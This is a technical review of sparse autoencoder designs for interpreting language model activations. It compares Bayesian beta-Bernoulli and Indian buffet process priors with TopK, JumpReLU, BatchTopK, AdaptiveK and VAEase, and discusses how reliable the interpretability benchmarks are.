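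|---|---|---|
| 79% of tokens | −1.9 | −2.7τ² |
| 1 token in 10 | 3.2 | 4.4τ² |
| 1 token in 100 | 6.6 | 9.2τ² |
| 1 token in 10,000 | 13.3 | 18.4τ² |
| 1 token in a million | 19.9 | 27.6τ² |

The frequency in the first row is the estimate for the most common latent in the earlier Zipf example. Its penalty is negative because a latent that is on most of the time is more surprising when it is off than when it is on.

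The beta-Bernoulli model discourages splitting latents. If one latent becomes two that are each active half as often, the L0 penalty stays the same, but each activation takes about one more bit to encode under the model. Replacing the San Francisco latent in Claude 3 Sonnet's smallest dictionary with eleven equally common ones would add about 3.5 bits per activation. The more specific latents would have to improve reconstruction enough to offset this.

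The model also makes it harder for a dictionary to keep a rare latent, even one that matches a real feature, by an amount that depends on the noise. Ayonrinde and colleagues report that the GPT-2 dictionary explains 93% of the variance. If the other 7% is noise spread evenly over the 768 entries of the activation vector, a latent active on one token in 100 has to explain at least 0.08% of a typical token's variance to be worth activating, and one active on one token in a million has to explain 0.25%. The 7 bits for the activation's strength add 0.09 percentage points to both thresholds. An average active latent explains about 1.4%, so the higher threshold would remove weak activations of rare latents but keep most strong ones. By the same calculation, the prior would allow many more than 65 active latents, because with hundreds of entries per activation vector, even a small improvement in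 fit outweighs 20 extra bits.

However, the frequencies change during training. A latent that loses its weak activations becomes rarer, which increases the penalty on its remaining ones. Rare latents already tend to stop activating entirely in ordinary training, and a frequency-dependent penalty would make this more likely.

### A price on latents instead of activations

The Indian buffet process can also lead to a very different penalty. Broderick, Kulis and Jordan (2012), in *MAD-Bayes*, start from the linear-Gaussian model, in which every strength is 1, and let the noise variance τ² shrink to zero. If α stayed fixed, the prior would lose all influence in this limit, and the best table could give each item its own feature. They therefore shrink α at the same time, setting

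α = exp(−q/2τ²)

for some constant q. (They write λ² for q.) The formula for P([Z]) contains α once for each of the K₊ columns in use. When one multiplies −ln P([Z]) by 2τ², these factors contribute qK₊. The other terms, which depend on how many items have each feature, do not grow as fast as 1/τ², so they vanish. What remains is

‖X − ZA‖² + qK₊

where X holds the data, Z is the table, and A holds the features' directions. The penalty applies to the number of features in use and not to the number of ones in the table. A feature costs q whether one item has it or all of them do.

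An L0 penalty does the opposite, increasing with every 1 in the table but adding nothing for an additional column. Each objective therefore limits only one of the two numbers that a sparse autoencoder leaves open. A dictionary with a separate latent for each token has an L0 of 1, so its L0 penalty is very small, but its penalty under the other objective is qN for N tokens.

The full prior includes both penalties, but with realistic settings nearly all of the total comes from the ones. Take a million tokens, α = 65 and a column with 1,000 ones. The formula for P([Z]) gives a penalty of about 11,400 bits for placing the ones, or 11.4 per activation. The column's factor of α reduces that total by 6 bits, so the penalty for opening a column is slightly negative. The small-noise limit reverses this balance only because α, and with it the expected number of features per item, goes to zero.

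The limit leads to a fast algorithm. For each item, it switches each feature on or off, whichever gives the lower objective. It then subtracts the item's active features and, if the squared length of the remainder exceeds q, adds that remainder as a new feature. After each pass through the data, it recomputes all the directions by least squares. The algorithm always stops after finitely many steps, though possibly at a solution that is only locally optimal.

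Broderick and colleagues tested the new algorithm on Griffiths and Ghahramani's 100 photographs of four objects, for which a natural answer is five features, one for the table top and one for each object. Gibbs sampling took about 8,500 seconds and found ten features. The new algorithm took 0.36 seconds per run and found six in the best of 1,000 runs. A variant that eliminates the directions from the objective found five. They set q to 1 and aimed only to show that reasonable values of q exist, so an analyst who doesn't know the number of features has to choose q instead.

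### Description length

In the description-length formula of Ayonrinde and colleagues, naming an active latent takes log₂ m bits, however common the latent is. They also give a more precise measure, which adds up the entropies of the latents. For the on/off part of a latent with frequency π, the entropy is

H(π) = π log₂((1 − π)/π) − log₂(1 − π)

The first term is the beta-Bernoulli penalty for an activation multiplied by how often the latent activates. The second is a small penalty on every token, even when the latent is off. Measured this way, description length agrees exactly with the beta-Bernoulli model with known frequencies.

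The savings can be large. The table shows how many bits per token it takes to specify which latents are active when 25,000 latents have an average L0 of 50 and frequencies that follow the Zipf curve with an offset of 6.8.

| Method | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Name each active latent separately | 730 |
| One shared probability, as with an L0 penalty | 520 |
| Exactly 50 active, all sets equally likely, as with TopK | 516 |
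| Each latent's own probability, as in the beta-Bernoulli model | about 370 |

Entropy also gives a rule for when to give the combination of two features, A and B, its own latent. Doing so always lowers L0, but Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the resulting three latents ("only A", "only B" and "both") need fewer bits than the original two only if A and B are correlated strongly enough. For example, if each occurs on 10% of tokens and they are independent, two latents take 0.938 bits per token and three take 0.954. Three take fewer bits once A and B occur together on more than about 2.4% of tokens, compared with 1% under independence.

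This example leaves out the bits needed to encode the strength of each active latent. If each strength takes another 7 bits, the dictionary with three latents saves 0.07 bits per token even when A and B are independent, and it becomes the better choice. This holds only when a single strength can describe both features.

When features form a hierarchy, the beta-Bernoulli model, like an L0 penalty, can favor a dictionary that lacks the general feature. Suppose that animals appear on 2% of tokens and that half of them are birds. Coded independently, latents for "animal" and "bird", both active on birds, take 0.222 bits per token, while latents for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.162. The beta-Bernoulli model therefore favors the second pair, which has no general animal latent. This is another case of feature absorption. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the best code first specifies whether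 there is an animal and then, only if there is, whether it is a bird. This code takes 0.161 bits here and keeps the general latent, but it requires a prior in which one latent's probability depends on another.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their criterion on images of handwritten digits, using autoencoders of different sizes with about the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes. This result supports the idea that shorter codes can be easier to interpret, although it comes from simple images. The method requires training and comparing many autoencoders. They leave it to future work to include the entropy in the loss, possibly through a Bayesian prior.

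### Neural encoders with a beta-Bernoulli prior

Researchers have put such priors into the loss for other kinds of data, mostly with variational autoencoders. The encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a probability distribution over codes. Training draws a code from that distribution, decodes it, and adds a penalty called the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution departs from the prior. For a latent that the encoder switches on with probability ω when the prior probability is π, the penalty is

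ω ln(ω/π) + (1 − ω) ln((1 − ω)/(1 − π))

As ω goes from 0 to 1, this term rises by exactly ln((1 − π)/π), the penalty derived above. *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (Solomon, Leburu and Chung, 2026) uses the term to reconstruct images from incomplete measurements. Each latent has a spike-and-slab prior, meaning that it is either exactly zero or drawn from a normal distribution. All latents share one π, so the penalty is no larger for rare latents than for common ones.

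Singh, Ling and Doshi-Velez, in *Structured Variational Autoencoders for the Beta-Bernoulli Process*, give each latent its own probability, using the stick-breaking construction cut off at 100 features. Each latent's switch is either 0 or 1, so training can't adjust it in small steps. During training, they replace it with Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation that can take any value in between. The feature probabilities belong to the whole data set, but an encoder sees only one item at a time. The 2014 model from *Indian Buffet Process Deep Generative Models for Semi-Supervised Classification* computed these probabilities separately for each item. Singh and colleagues found that this left them near the prior, and instead learn one set of probabilities shared by all items.

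On handwritten digits, either change alone lowered the test score from 104.5 to about 96 (lower is better), and both together lowered it to 86.5. But the prior did not control the number of active features. With α = 10, the average digit used about 18, even after Singh and colleagues increased the weight of the term that ties the feature probabilities to the prior. They conclude that the prior does not regularize the model enough, because using more features reduces the reconstruction error. Based on the GPT-2 calculation above, the same would probably happen with language model activations.

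*Improving Disentangled Representation Learning with the Beta Bernoulli Process* (Gyawali, Li and colleagues, 2019) used a related prior to help a variational autoencoder separate the factors behind its data.

*Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis* (Mittal, Sajda and Paisley, 2020) uses greedy search instead of an encoder to build each item's code. The search starts with no active features, repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit after subtracting a penalty for using it, and stops when no addition helps. A neural network then turns the binary code into weights for a dictionary. On handwritten digits, the model used only a small subset of its 75 available features.

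Their cost for activating feature k is

ψ(bₖ) − ψ(aₖ)

where aₖ and bₖ are roughly the numbers of items with and without the feature, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. For a common feature, the cost is therefore about ln(bₖ/aₖ), the frequency-dependent cost again. For an unused feature, aₖ is only 1/75 with their settings, and ψ is hugely negative near zero. In a data set of 60,000 digits, a feature that one digit uses costs 17 bits and a feature that none uses costs 125. Averaging exactly over the unknown frequency would give 22 bits. The gap comes from the approximation and grows with the number of features. With a million, an unused feature would cost more than a million bits, and once dead it would almost certainly stay dead.

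*Bayesian Beta-Bernoulli Process Sparse Coding with Deep Neural Networks* (Mittal, Yang and colleagues, 2023) continues this line of work with another iterative algorithm for discrete codes.

### A variational autoencoder on language model activations

In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) tested whether the variational approach improves dictionaries for language models. They expected random noise in the code to favor general features, because noise blurs the difference between nearly identical latents. Their main experiments used 512-dimensional activations from a one-layer language model, a dictionary of 2,048 latents, and TopK with k = 256. The prior was a standard normal distribution, which gives a latent zero probability of being exactly zero, so the experiments did not test the beta-Bernoulli model.

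In the first version, which fixed the variance and added no noise, the KL divergence reduces to half the sum of the squared strengths, so the method is just TopK with a penalty on squared strengths. After matching five details of the code, such as weight initialization, Baker and Li could not detect a difference between the two in 13 training runs of each. A squared penalty doesn't favor general features either. Splitting a strength of c between two identical latents reduces the sum of squares from c² to c²/2, so the penalty favors duplicates. Under a beta-Bernoulli prior, a duplicate would add the penalty for another activation.

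In the second version, the autoencoder added noise to the strengths and then selected the 256 largest. It explained 33% of the variance, compared with 90% for ordinary TopK. Removing the KL penalty raised this only to 35%, so the noise caused almost all of the drop. The 256th and 257th largest strengths typically differ by about 0.0001, and the smallest noise level the code allowed was 0.05, so the noise largely determined which latents were selected. When Baker and Li ran the same token through one trained autoencoder twice, the two selections shared only about 50 of their 256 latents, compared with 32 expected by chance.

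The selections were much more stable with JumpReLU thresholds in place of TopK. At the lowest noise levels, two passes shared about five in six latents. But the dictionary explained only 78% of the variance, compared with 92% without noise. Baker and Li suggest applying randomness to the decision to switch a latent on, as Gumbel-softmax does, and name a spike-and-slab prior as another option. They tested one small model at one layer, so larger models could behave differently.

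### Why no one seems to have trained one

No published autoencoder trained on language model activations appears to use an Indian buffet process, beta-Bernoulli or spike-and-slab prior. VAEase, a hybrid of sparse and variational autoencoders, does not use one. *Sparse Infinite Random Feature Latent Variable Modeling* (Zhang, 2022) uses repeated random sampling to fit an Indian buffet process model to texts rather than to language model activations.

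The closest relative is probably the autoencoder in Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, which they trained on activations from Meta's Llama 3.2-1B. It rounds every latent to 0 or 1. For each batch of 512 tokens, it computes the share x of tokens on which each latent is active, and adds to the loss a small multiple of the sum of

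−x log₂ x

A second penalty discourages latents from varying together. For a rare latent, −x log₂ x grows with x at a rate of log₂(1/x) − 1.44, which is close to the beta-Bernoulli penalty. Cho and colleagues report that their method avoids latents active on a large share of inputs and finds more interpretable features than the methods they compared it with.

However, the lowest nonzero frequency that can be measured in a batch of 512 tokens is one in 512, so a latent that is active once in the batch adds 9 bits to the penalty whether its true frequency is one in 1,000 or one in a million. The penalty also peaks when a latent is active on 37% of the tokens, and further activations lower it. Since the method has no distribution over frequencies, it can't be used to predict how many features remain to be found.

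Estimating rare frequencies would not be hard for a full beta-Bernoulli autoencoder. A running count for each latent would be enough, since an error by a factor of two changes the penalty by only one bit. Random switches are a bigger problem. In a dictionary with 33.6 million latents, like the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, a one in 100,000 chance of each irrelevant latent switching on would activate 336 of them on every token, more than that dictionary's average L0. Gumbel-softmax avoids hard switches during training, but its values are never exactly zero, so the decoder would have to add up all 33.6 million directions for each token instead of about 300.

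One could avoid both problems by keeping an ordinary JumpReLU encoder and multiplying each latent's L0 penalty by log₂((1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ), with πᵢ taken from the running counts. This would test whether a frequency-dependent penalty produces better latents, but the Indian buffet process would have little influence. In a billion tokens, a latent active on one token in a million has 1,000 activations, and the prior adds the equivalent of less than one activation. The parameters α, c and σ would matter mainly for latents with few activations, and the experimenter would still choose the dictionary size.

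## Letting the number of active features vary with the input

A sparse autoencoder can let L0 vary from token to token without a beta-Bernoulli prior. TopK changes which latents are active on each token but fixes how many. Other designs let the number vary, and at the same average L0 the recent ones mostly reconstruct activations at least as well as TopK. They can also be used to test the priors. L0 would stay within a narrow range if features switched on independently, but it varies more widely than that in trained dictionaries.

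### How much L0 should vary

Under the Indian buffet process, the number of active features in a single token follows a Poisson(α) distribution. When α = 50, this gives about 50 ± 7 features, and the count varies less than that between tokens from the same data set.

How much less depends on the frequencies. Suppose that latent i switches on with a known probability πᵢ, independently of the other latents. A switch of this kind has variance πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), and the variances of independent switches add up:

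mean of L0 = π₁ + π₂ + … + πₘ

variance of L0 = π₁(1 − π₁) + π₂(1 − π₂) + … + πₘ(1 − πₘ)

Each term in the second sum is at most as large as the matching term in the first, so the variance cannot exceed the mean, whatever the frequencies are. The mean exceeds the variance by the sum of the πᵢ², which comes mostly from common latents. In the buffet process, the expected value of this sum is the expected number of dishes that two customers share, α(1 − σ)/(1 + c).

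| Assumption, all with an average L0 of 50 | Variance of L0 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| TopK with k = 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Buffet process, α only | 25 | 5.0 |
| Buffet process, c = 1, σ = 0.5 | 37.5 | 6.1 |
| 25,000 latents on the Zipf curve with an offset of 6.8 | 45 | 6.7 |
| 25,000 latents, all with the same frequency | 49.9 | 7.1 |

The prior in the last row, which corresponds to an L0 penalty, also gives a nearly Poisson count, so such a count is not unique to the buffet process.

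If the measured variance is larger than the mean, the switches are not independent, and some latents tend to be active together. This happens when their frequencies depend on the kind of token. Suppose that half of all tokens have 30 active latents on average and the other half have 70, with independent switches within each half. The average is still 50, but the difference between the halves adds 20² = 400 to the variance, and the standard deviation rises to about 21.

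A variance below the mean would not prove independence, though. Features that exclude each other, such as those for different initial letters, make L0 vary less, which can hide the effect of latents that occur together. The shape of the distribution provides another check, because a sum of independent on/off variables always has a single peak. Two separate peaks would therefore rule out independence even if the variance were small.

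### Thresholds

L1 and L0 penalties leave the count free because they put a price on each latent and set no total. Consider one latent whose direction has length one, and let a be the amount of that direction in the activation that the other latents leave unexplained. The strength z that minimizes the loss is

- a − λ/2 under an L1 penalty if a is above λ/2, and otherwise 0
- a under an L0 penalty if a is above √λ, and otherwise 0

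With λ = 1 and a = 1.2, the L1 penalty reduces the strength to 0.7, while the L0 penalty leaves it at 1.2. With either penalty, a token's L0 is the number of latents that pass their threshold.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, build the second rule into the encoder. In their JumpReLU autoencoder, latent i passes on its detector's output unchanged if the output exceeds a threshold θᵢ, and is zero otherwise. Learning θᵢ is awkward, because a tiny change in the threshold usually switches nothing on or off. The loss on a given token then stays the same, and training gets no hint which way to move. But the average loss over all tokens does change, at the rate

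(average of Iᵢ − λ) · pᵢ(θᵢ), where Iᵢ = 2θᵢ vᵢ · (x − x̂)

Here pᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of detector outputs at the threshold, and the average is over the tokens with those outputs. Raising the threshold switches the latent off on these tokens, which lowers the penalty by λ and adds Iᵢ to the squared error for each one. Training estimates the rate from outputs in a narrow window around θᵢ, and the threshold settles where the average Iᵢ equals λ.

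For a latent that does not overlap with any other, the balance is at θᵢ = √λ, the same value for every such latent. Under a beta-Bernoulli prior, the threshold would instead depend on how often the latent is active. With the penalties derived in the previous section, a latent active on one token in 100 would need a strength of 3.0τ, and one active on one token in a million would need 5.3τ, where τ is the standard deviation of the noise. JumpReLU could represent this difference, since each latent has its own θᵢ, but its loss applies the same λ to all latents.

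Because λ controls the average L0 only indirectly, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried a penalty with a target T:

λ(L0/T − 1)²

This worked about as well and brought L0 close to the target. As written in the paper, the penalty applies to each token separately, so its average over tokens includes the term λ · (variance of L0)/T². This term discourages L0 from varying between tokens, which makes the autoencoder somewhat more like TopK.

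### One budget for the whole batch

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, still choose L0 directly but apply the limit to a batch of tokens. For n tokens, the encoder computes all n × m detector outputs, keeps the nk largest and sets the rest to zero. The average L0 is then k, but individual tokens can have more or fewer than k active features.

The tokens from the first section's table make a small batch. The detector outputs below are invented, and k is 2.

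| Token | Country | Noun | Starts with C | Verb | (no label) | L0, TopK | L0, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Peru | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| cat | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| sing | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |

TopK keeps the two largest outputs in each row, so it drops "starts with C" (0.6) from Canada and keeps "noun" (0.3) on sing. BatchTopK keeps the eight largest outputs in the whole table, all of which are at least 0.6, so Canada has three active latents and sing has one. If the latents' directions are perpendicular and their outputs have the right strengths, leaving out a latent of strength z adds z² to the squared error. Keeping the 0.6 instead of the 0.3 then lowers the batch's squared error by 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27.

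If latents had perpendicular directions, BatchTopK could never do worse than TopK, because it always keeps the largest strengths. Real directions overlap, so a weak latent may matter more than a strong one. Ayonrinde calls the assumption that larger strengths matter more the "Monotonic Importance Heuristic", and notes that JumpReLU depends on it less because its separate thresholds avoid comparing latents that may have different natural scales. The assumption may also explain the "activation lottery" that Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues describe in *Distribution-aware feature selection for SAEs*, in which a few latents with very large strengths can take up much of a batch's budget, leaving less for weaker, more informative ones.

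After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the budget with a fixed threshold so that a token's code does not depend on the other tokens in the batch. The threshold is the smallest output that survives in each batch, averaged over many batches. The finished autoencoder is a JumpReLU autoencoder with one threshold for all latents. Lubana and colleagues explain that TopK in effect sets a separate penalty per active latent for each token, at whatever level makes exactly k latents worth activating, while BatchTopK sets one penalty for the whole batch. BatchTopK remains in use, for example in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

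Ayonrinde's Mutual Choice autoencoder allocates its budget as BatchTopK does and adds the loss for dying latents described earlier. His Feature Choice autoencoder reverses TopK by activating each latent i on a quota of mᵢ tokens, those where its detector output is highest, rather than activating k latents on each token. In the batch above, quotas of three tokens for "noun", two each for "country" and "starts with C", and one for "verb" would reproduce the BatchTopK result. The unlabelled latent would also need a quota of at least one to count as alive, which would activate it on Peru at a strength of 0.2 whether or not that helped.

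The quotas follow the Zipf curve with an offset of 6.8. With Ayonrinde's batches of 1,536 tokens and about 0.8% of latents active on average, the rarest latents get one or two tokens per batch. Equal quotas recovered over 10% less of the language model's performance. Because every latent has a quota, Feature Choice has no dead latents, even with 34 million latents. This is true whether or not the latents correspond to anything in the language model.

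### Predicting the count from the text

In the designs so far, L0 depends on how strongly the detectors respond. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) choose L0 first. They had GPT-4.1-mini grade the complexity of texts from 0 to 10, based on six qualities such as vocabulary, sentence structure and density of ideas. They then trained a linear probe to predict the grade from a weighted sum of the entries in the activation of a text's last token. On Gemma-2-2B, the correlation between its predictions and the grades was 0.79.

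The predicted grade c determines how many latents TopK keeps:

k = 20 + 300/(1 + e^(−6(c/10 − 0.5)))

The simplest text gets 34 latents, text with a grade of 5 gets 170, and the most complex text gets 306. Training first fits the probe alone, then the autoencoder with the probe frozen, and finally both together, with a penalty that keeps the probe's weights close to their earlier values.

The weakest step is inferring the number of features from complexity. A language model grades how hard a whole text is to read, but the activation comes from the text's last token, which may be a comma. Even for the whole text, the grade need not match the number of features needed to represent it.

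### Gating the noise

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, let the count emerge from a variational autoencoder, which they call VAEase. For each latent, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a noise level σ (here not the discount parameter). The code is z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The KL penalty for one latent is

(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)/2

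The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case the latent carries no information about the token. It grows as the latent becomes more precise, reaching 4.1 + μ²/2 at σ = 0.01.

In an ordinary variational autoencoder, unused latents send pure noise to the decoder. With a linear decoder, each adds σ²‖v‖² to the expected squared error, where v is its direction. Training can avoid this only by shrinking v to zero, which disables the latent for every token. The result is a code with the same active latents throughout. VAEase multiplies z by 1 − σ before decoding, which changes the noise term to

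σ²(1 − σ)²‖v‖²

This is zero at both σ = 0 and σ = 1, so a latent can be inactive on one token and precise on the next while keeping the same direction. The experimenter does not set k or λ.

Suppose that the data lie on several surfaces, possibly of different dimensions, and that the model has at least as many latents as the sum of those dimensions. Lu and colleagues prove that at the lowest possible loss, as the assumed noise goes to zero, the number of active latents at nearly every point equals the dimension of its surface. In a test with three four-dimensional subspaces, VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 latents. A TopK autoencoder with k = 4 used 10, 10 and 7, because it activated different sets of latents for points in the same subspace. The count estimates dimension rather than the number of features, since a four-dimensional surface could come from four features or from one feature that varies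 in four ways.

### Reconstruction at the same average L0

Researchers compare these designs by squared error and by damage, which is how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. The table lists the main comparisons, which the papers report mostly as curves. JumpReLU's L0 values are approximate in the comparisons with BatchTopK.

| Comparison | Model and layer | Latents | Average L0 | Result |
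|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK and TopK | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 12,288 | 16, 32, 64 | BatchTopK has lower error and less damage |
| BatchTopK and TopK | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 16, 32, 64 | BatchTopK has lower error and less damage |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 12,288 | 16, 32, 64 | BatchTopK has lower error and less damage |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 16, 32, 64 | BatchTopK has lower error, but less damage only at 16 |
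| JumpReLU and TopK | Gemma 2 9B, layers 9, 20 and 31 | 131,000 | Various | JumpReLU is as good or slightly better |
| Mutual Choice, Feature Choice and TopK | GPT-2 small, layer 6 | 3,072 to 24,576 | 0.8% of latents | TopK does more damage |

It is unclear whether BatchTopK or JumpReLU is better. Bussmann and colleagues trained on one billion tokens, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on eight billion, so JumpReLU may not have performed as well as it could in the comparison with BatchTopK.

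On 512-dimensional activations from a Pythia model, VAEase had a lower error than TopK and used fewer active latents. Its error was 39.5 with 22.5 active latents on average, against 45.1 with 30 for TopK and 46.2 with 38.2 for an L1 penalty. The ordinary variational autoencoder did worst, with an error of 48.0 and 87.9 active latents. But all these autoencoders had only 300 latents, fewer than the activation has dimensions, so they could not have represented superposition. The result may therefore not carry over to dictionaries of the usual size.

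Letting the number of active features vary is not enough for good reconstruction. The number varies in L1 autoencoders, yet in 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team reported on its website Transformer Circuits that TopK autoencoders, which fix the number, had much lower error at the same L0. The L1 penalty also lowers the strength of every active feature, which evidently increases the error more than a variable number reduces it.

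The AdaptiveK experiments allow a more direct test of whether the variation itself helps. Yao and colleagues report lower errors than TopK, BatchTopK and five other designs at the same sparsity on eight language models, with 16,384 latents and 250,000 training activations for each autoencoder. They also changed the steepness of the curve that turns complexity into k, which is 6 in the formula above. A flatter curve gives all texts similar numbers of latents, and a steeper one spreads them out. The results for Gemma-2-2B are:

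| Steepness | Lowest k | Highest k | Average k | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143 | 225 | 188 | 73.8% |
| 4 | 118 | 267 | 203 | 74.1% |
| 6 | 96 | 291 | 214 | 74.3% |
| 8 | 80 | 304 | 222 | 74.3% |
| 12 | 58 | 315 | 232 | 74.2% |

Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it is also evidence that matching k to complexity contributes little. From the first row to the last, the range of k triples and the average rises by 44 latents, yet the variance explained grows by only 0.4 percentage points. In another run, a higher ceiling raised the average k from 214 to 313 and the variance explained to 76.8%. At that rate, 44 more latents should have added about 1.1 points even without better matching. AdaptiveK's advantage over TopK may therefore come from another part of its training, such as the L1 penalty it keeps or the separate phases.

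### The counts in trained dictionaries

In one of their BatchTopK dictionaries, Bussmann and colleagues found tokens with a single active latent and others with more than 80. The average was probably 32, the value of k in their comparisons of dictionary sizes. If latents switched on independently and an average of 32 were active per token, the standard deviation would be at most 5.7, and the probability of one or fewer active latents would be below one in a trillion, as would the probability of more than 80. If k was 16 or 64 instead, one of the two extremes would be even less likely.

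The distribution also has a separate peak at the low end. In the blog post *BatchTopK*, which first described the method, the same researchers reported that this peak contains close to one token in 128. They had cut their texts into sequences of 128 tokens, so they suspected that the peak came from the special token that marks the start of a text, and the later paper confirms this. Nothing comes before this token, so its activation is always the same and one latent can memorize it.

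Ayonrinde also found two peaks, using sequences of 64 tokens. The start-of-text token again accounts for the lower one, at about 10 active latents. He suggests that an ideal autoencoder would need only one latent for this token, leaving the others for harder tokens. But with an average L0 of 32 and sequences of 128 tokens, reducing the first token from 32 latents to one frees only 31, or about a quarter of a latent for each of the other 127 tokens. Most of BatchTopK's advantage must therefore come from differences among ordinary tokens. JumpReLU's results fit this explanation, since it matched or slightly outperformed TopK even though Rajamanoharan and colleagues excluded special tokens from their measurements.

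The start-of-text token also shows why the variance alone is a poor test. By itself, the token would add only about 7.6 to the variance in this example, which could leave the total below the limit of 32. The second peak still rules out independence. But one artificial token is weak evidence about language, and a prior could treat it as a special case. The counts above 80 are stronger evidence because they belong to ordinary tokens.

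The spread also does not simply reflect larger activations passing more thresholds, at least for GPT-2, because Bussmann and colleagues normalized the activations first. Part of the spread could still come from the dictionary. If a token has a rare feature without a latent of its own, the autoencoder may approximate that feature with many latents that each fit partly, so the token's L0 would exceed its number of features.

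AdaptiveK's counts of active features also vary far more than they would if the features were independent, ranging from 96 to 291 with an average of 214. The formula for k imposes this range, so it is not evidence for or against independence. With a steepness of 2, the counts range from 143 to 225, which is about what independent features would produce in a test of 10,000 texts, and the reconstruction is almost as good.

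### Which designs resemble the buffet process

A variable number of active features is the least distinctive property of the Indian buffet process. Three others are more characteristic: each feature has its own frequency, learned from the data; rare features need stronger evidence than common ones; and the number of features has no limit. These designs all fix the dictionary size in advance, so none of them has the last property.

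| Design | What determines a token's L0 | How it treats rare latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Fixed at k | Same as common ones |
| L1 penalty, JumpReLU | Number of latents worth their price | Same price as common ones |
| BatchTopK, Mutual Choice | Its share of the batch's budget | Must be as strong as common ones |
| Feature Choice | How many latents pick the token | Smaller quota |
| AdaptiveK | Predicted complexity of the text | Same as common ones |
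| VAEase | Number of latents worth making precise | Same price as common ones |
| Indian buffet process | Independent switches | Higher price |

JumpReLU's rule for activating a latent is the closest to the buffet process, lacking only the frequency-based penalty described in the previous section. Feature Choice is closest in how often each latent is active. If each latent i picked its mᵢ tokens at random from the n available, a given token would have latent i with probability mᵢ/n, independently of the other latents, as in a beta-Bernoulli model with known frequencies. But Feature Choice takes those frequencies from a curve fitted to earlier dictionaries, whereas the buffet process infers them from the current tokens.

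AdaptiveK is the least like the buffet process, because a complex text makes many latents more likely at once. The counts in the BatchTopK dictionary suggest that this happens in the data to some extent. A buffet process can't reproduce these counts at any setting of α, c and σ, because those parameters change only the list of frequencies.

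## Whether variable sparsity makes features easier to interpret

The papers that introduced variable designs offer little evidence that a variable L0 makes latents easier to interpret, and lower error at the same average L0 does not establish it. The main comparisons from 2026 leave out plain TopK, the natural baseline. The best reason to expect a benefit is the theoretical argument that training favors blending features when a token has more of them than the limit on L0 allows.

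### How researchers measure interpretability

In one common test of interpretability, a language model describes what the texts that most activate a latent have in common. Another model then uses the description to predict whether the latent will activate on new texts. The test scores each latent separately, so a dictionary can score well even if it lacks many important features.

Probing starts from a concept instead of a latent. Researchers collect texts labeled for a property, such as the text's language or the profession of the person it describes, and find the few latents whose activity best separates the labels. They then train a simple classifier on those latents. High accuracy with a single latent is evidence that it matches the concept. But probing covers only concepts that someone has labeled. The classifier also learns its own threshold, so a latent that is weakly active on many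 unrelated tokens can still score well.

Absorption tests check whether more specific latents have displaced general ones, as happened to the latent for the letter "a". In the version that Yao and colleagues use, a probe finds the direction in the language model's activations that represents a word's initial letter. The absorption score for the word is A/(A + M), where M is the amount of that direction supplied by the latents expected to represent the letter, and A is the amount that other latents supply to make up the shortfall. A score of zero is best. The test detects only absorption, and only for first letters.

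Other tests change the latents and measure the effect. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example with only male professors and female nurses, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the latents most related to gender. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether switching off the latents for one class makes that class's classifier less accurate without affecting the others. RAVEL checks whether editing latents can change one fact and leave related ones alone, for example so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. SAEBench, the standard public test suite, includes all the tests described so far.

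None of them compares latents with the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore generates artificial activations in 768 dimensions from 16,384 known features, of which 34 are active at a time on average. Each feature has its own frequency, as in a beta-Bernoulli model with known probabilities. But the features are correlated, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature occurs only when a general one does. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries are probably also too small to hold every feature.

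When the true features are known, one can measure how closely the latents' directions match them and how well each latent's activity tracks its feature. Precision is the share of a latent's activations on which the feature is present. Recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. F1 combines the two into one score, where 1 is perfect. However, real features may not behave like the artificial ones. The rarest feature in *SynthSAEBench* occurs about once in 2,000 samples, so the benchmark lacks the long tail of rare features found in text.

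### How reliable the scores are

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each of the main SAEBench tests five times, with different random seeds, on one public dictionary for Gemma-2-2b. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be due to chance, at the 95% level.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
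|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated explanations | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, changing the chosen fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
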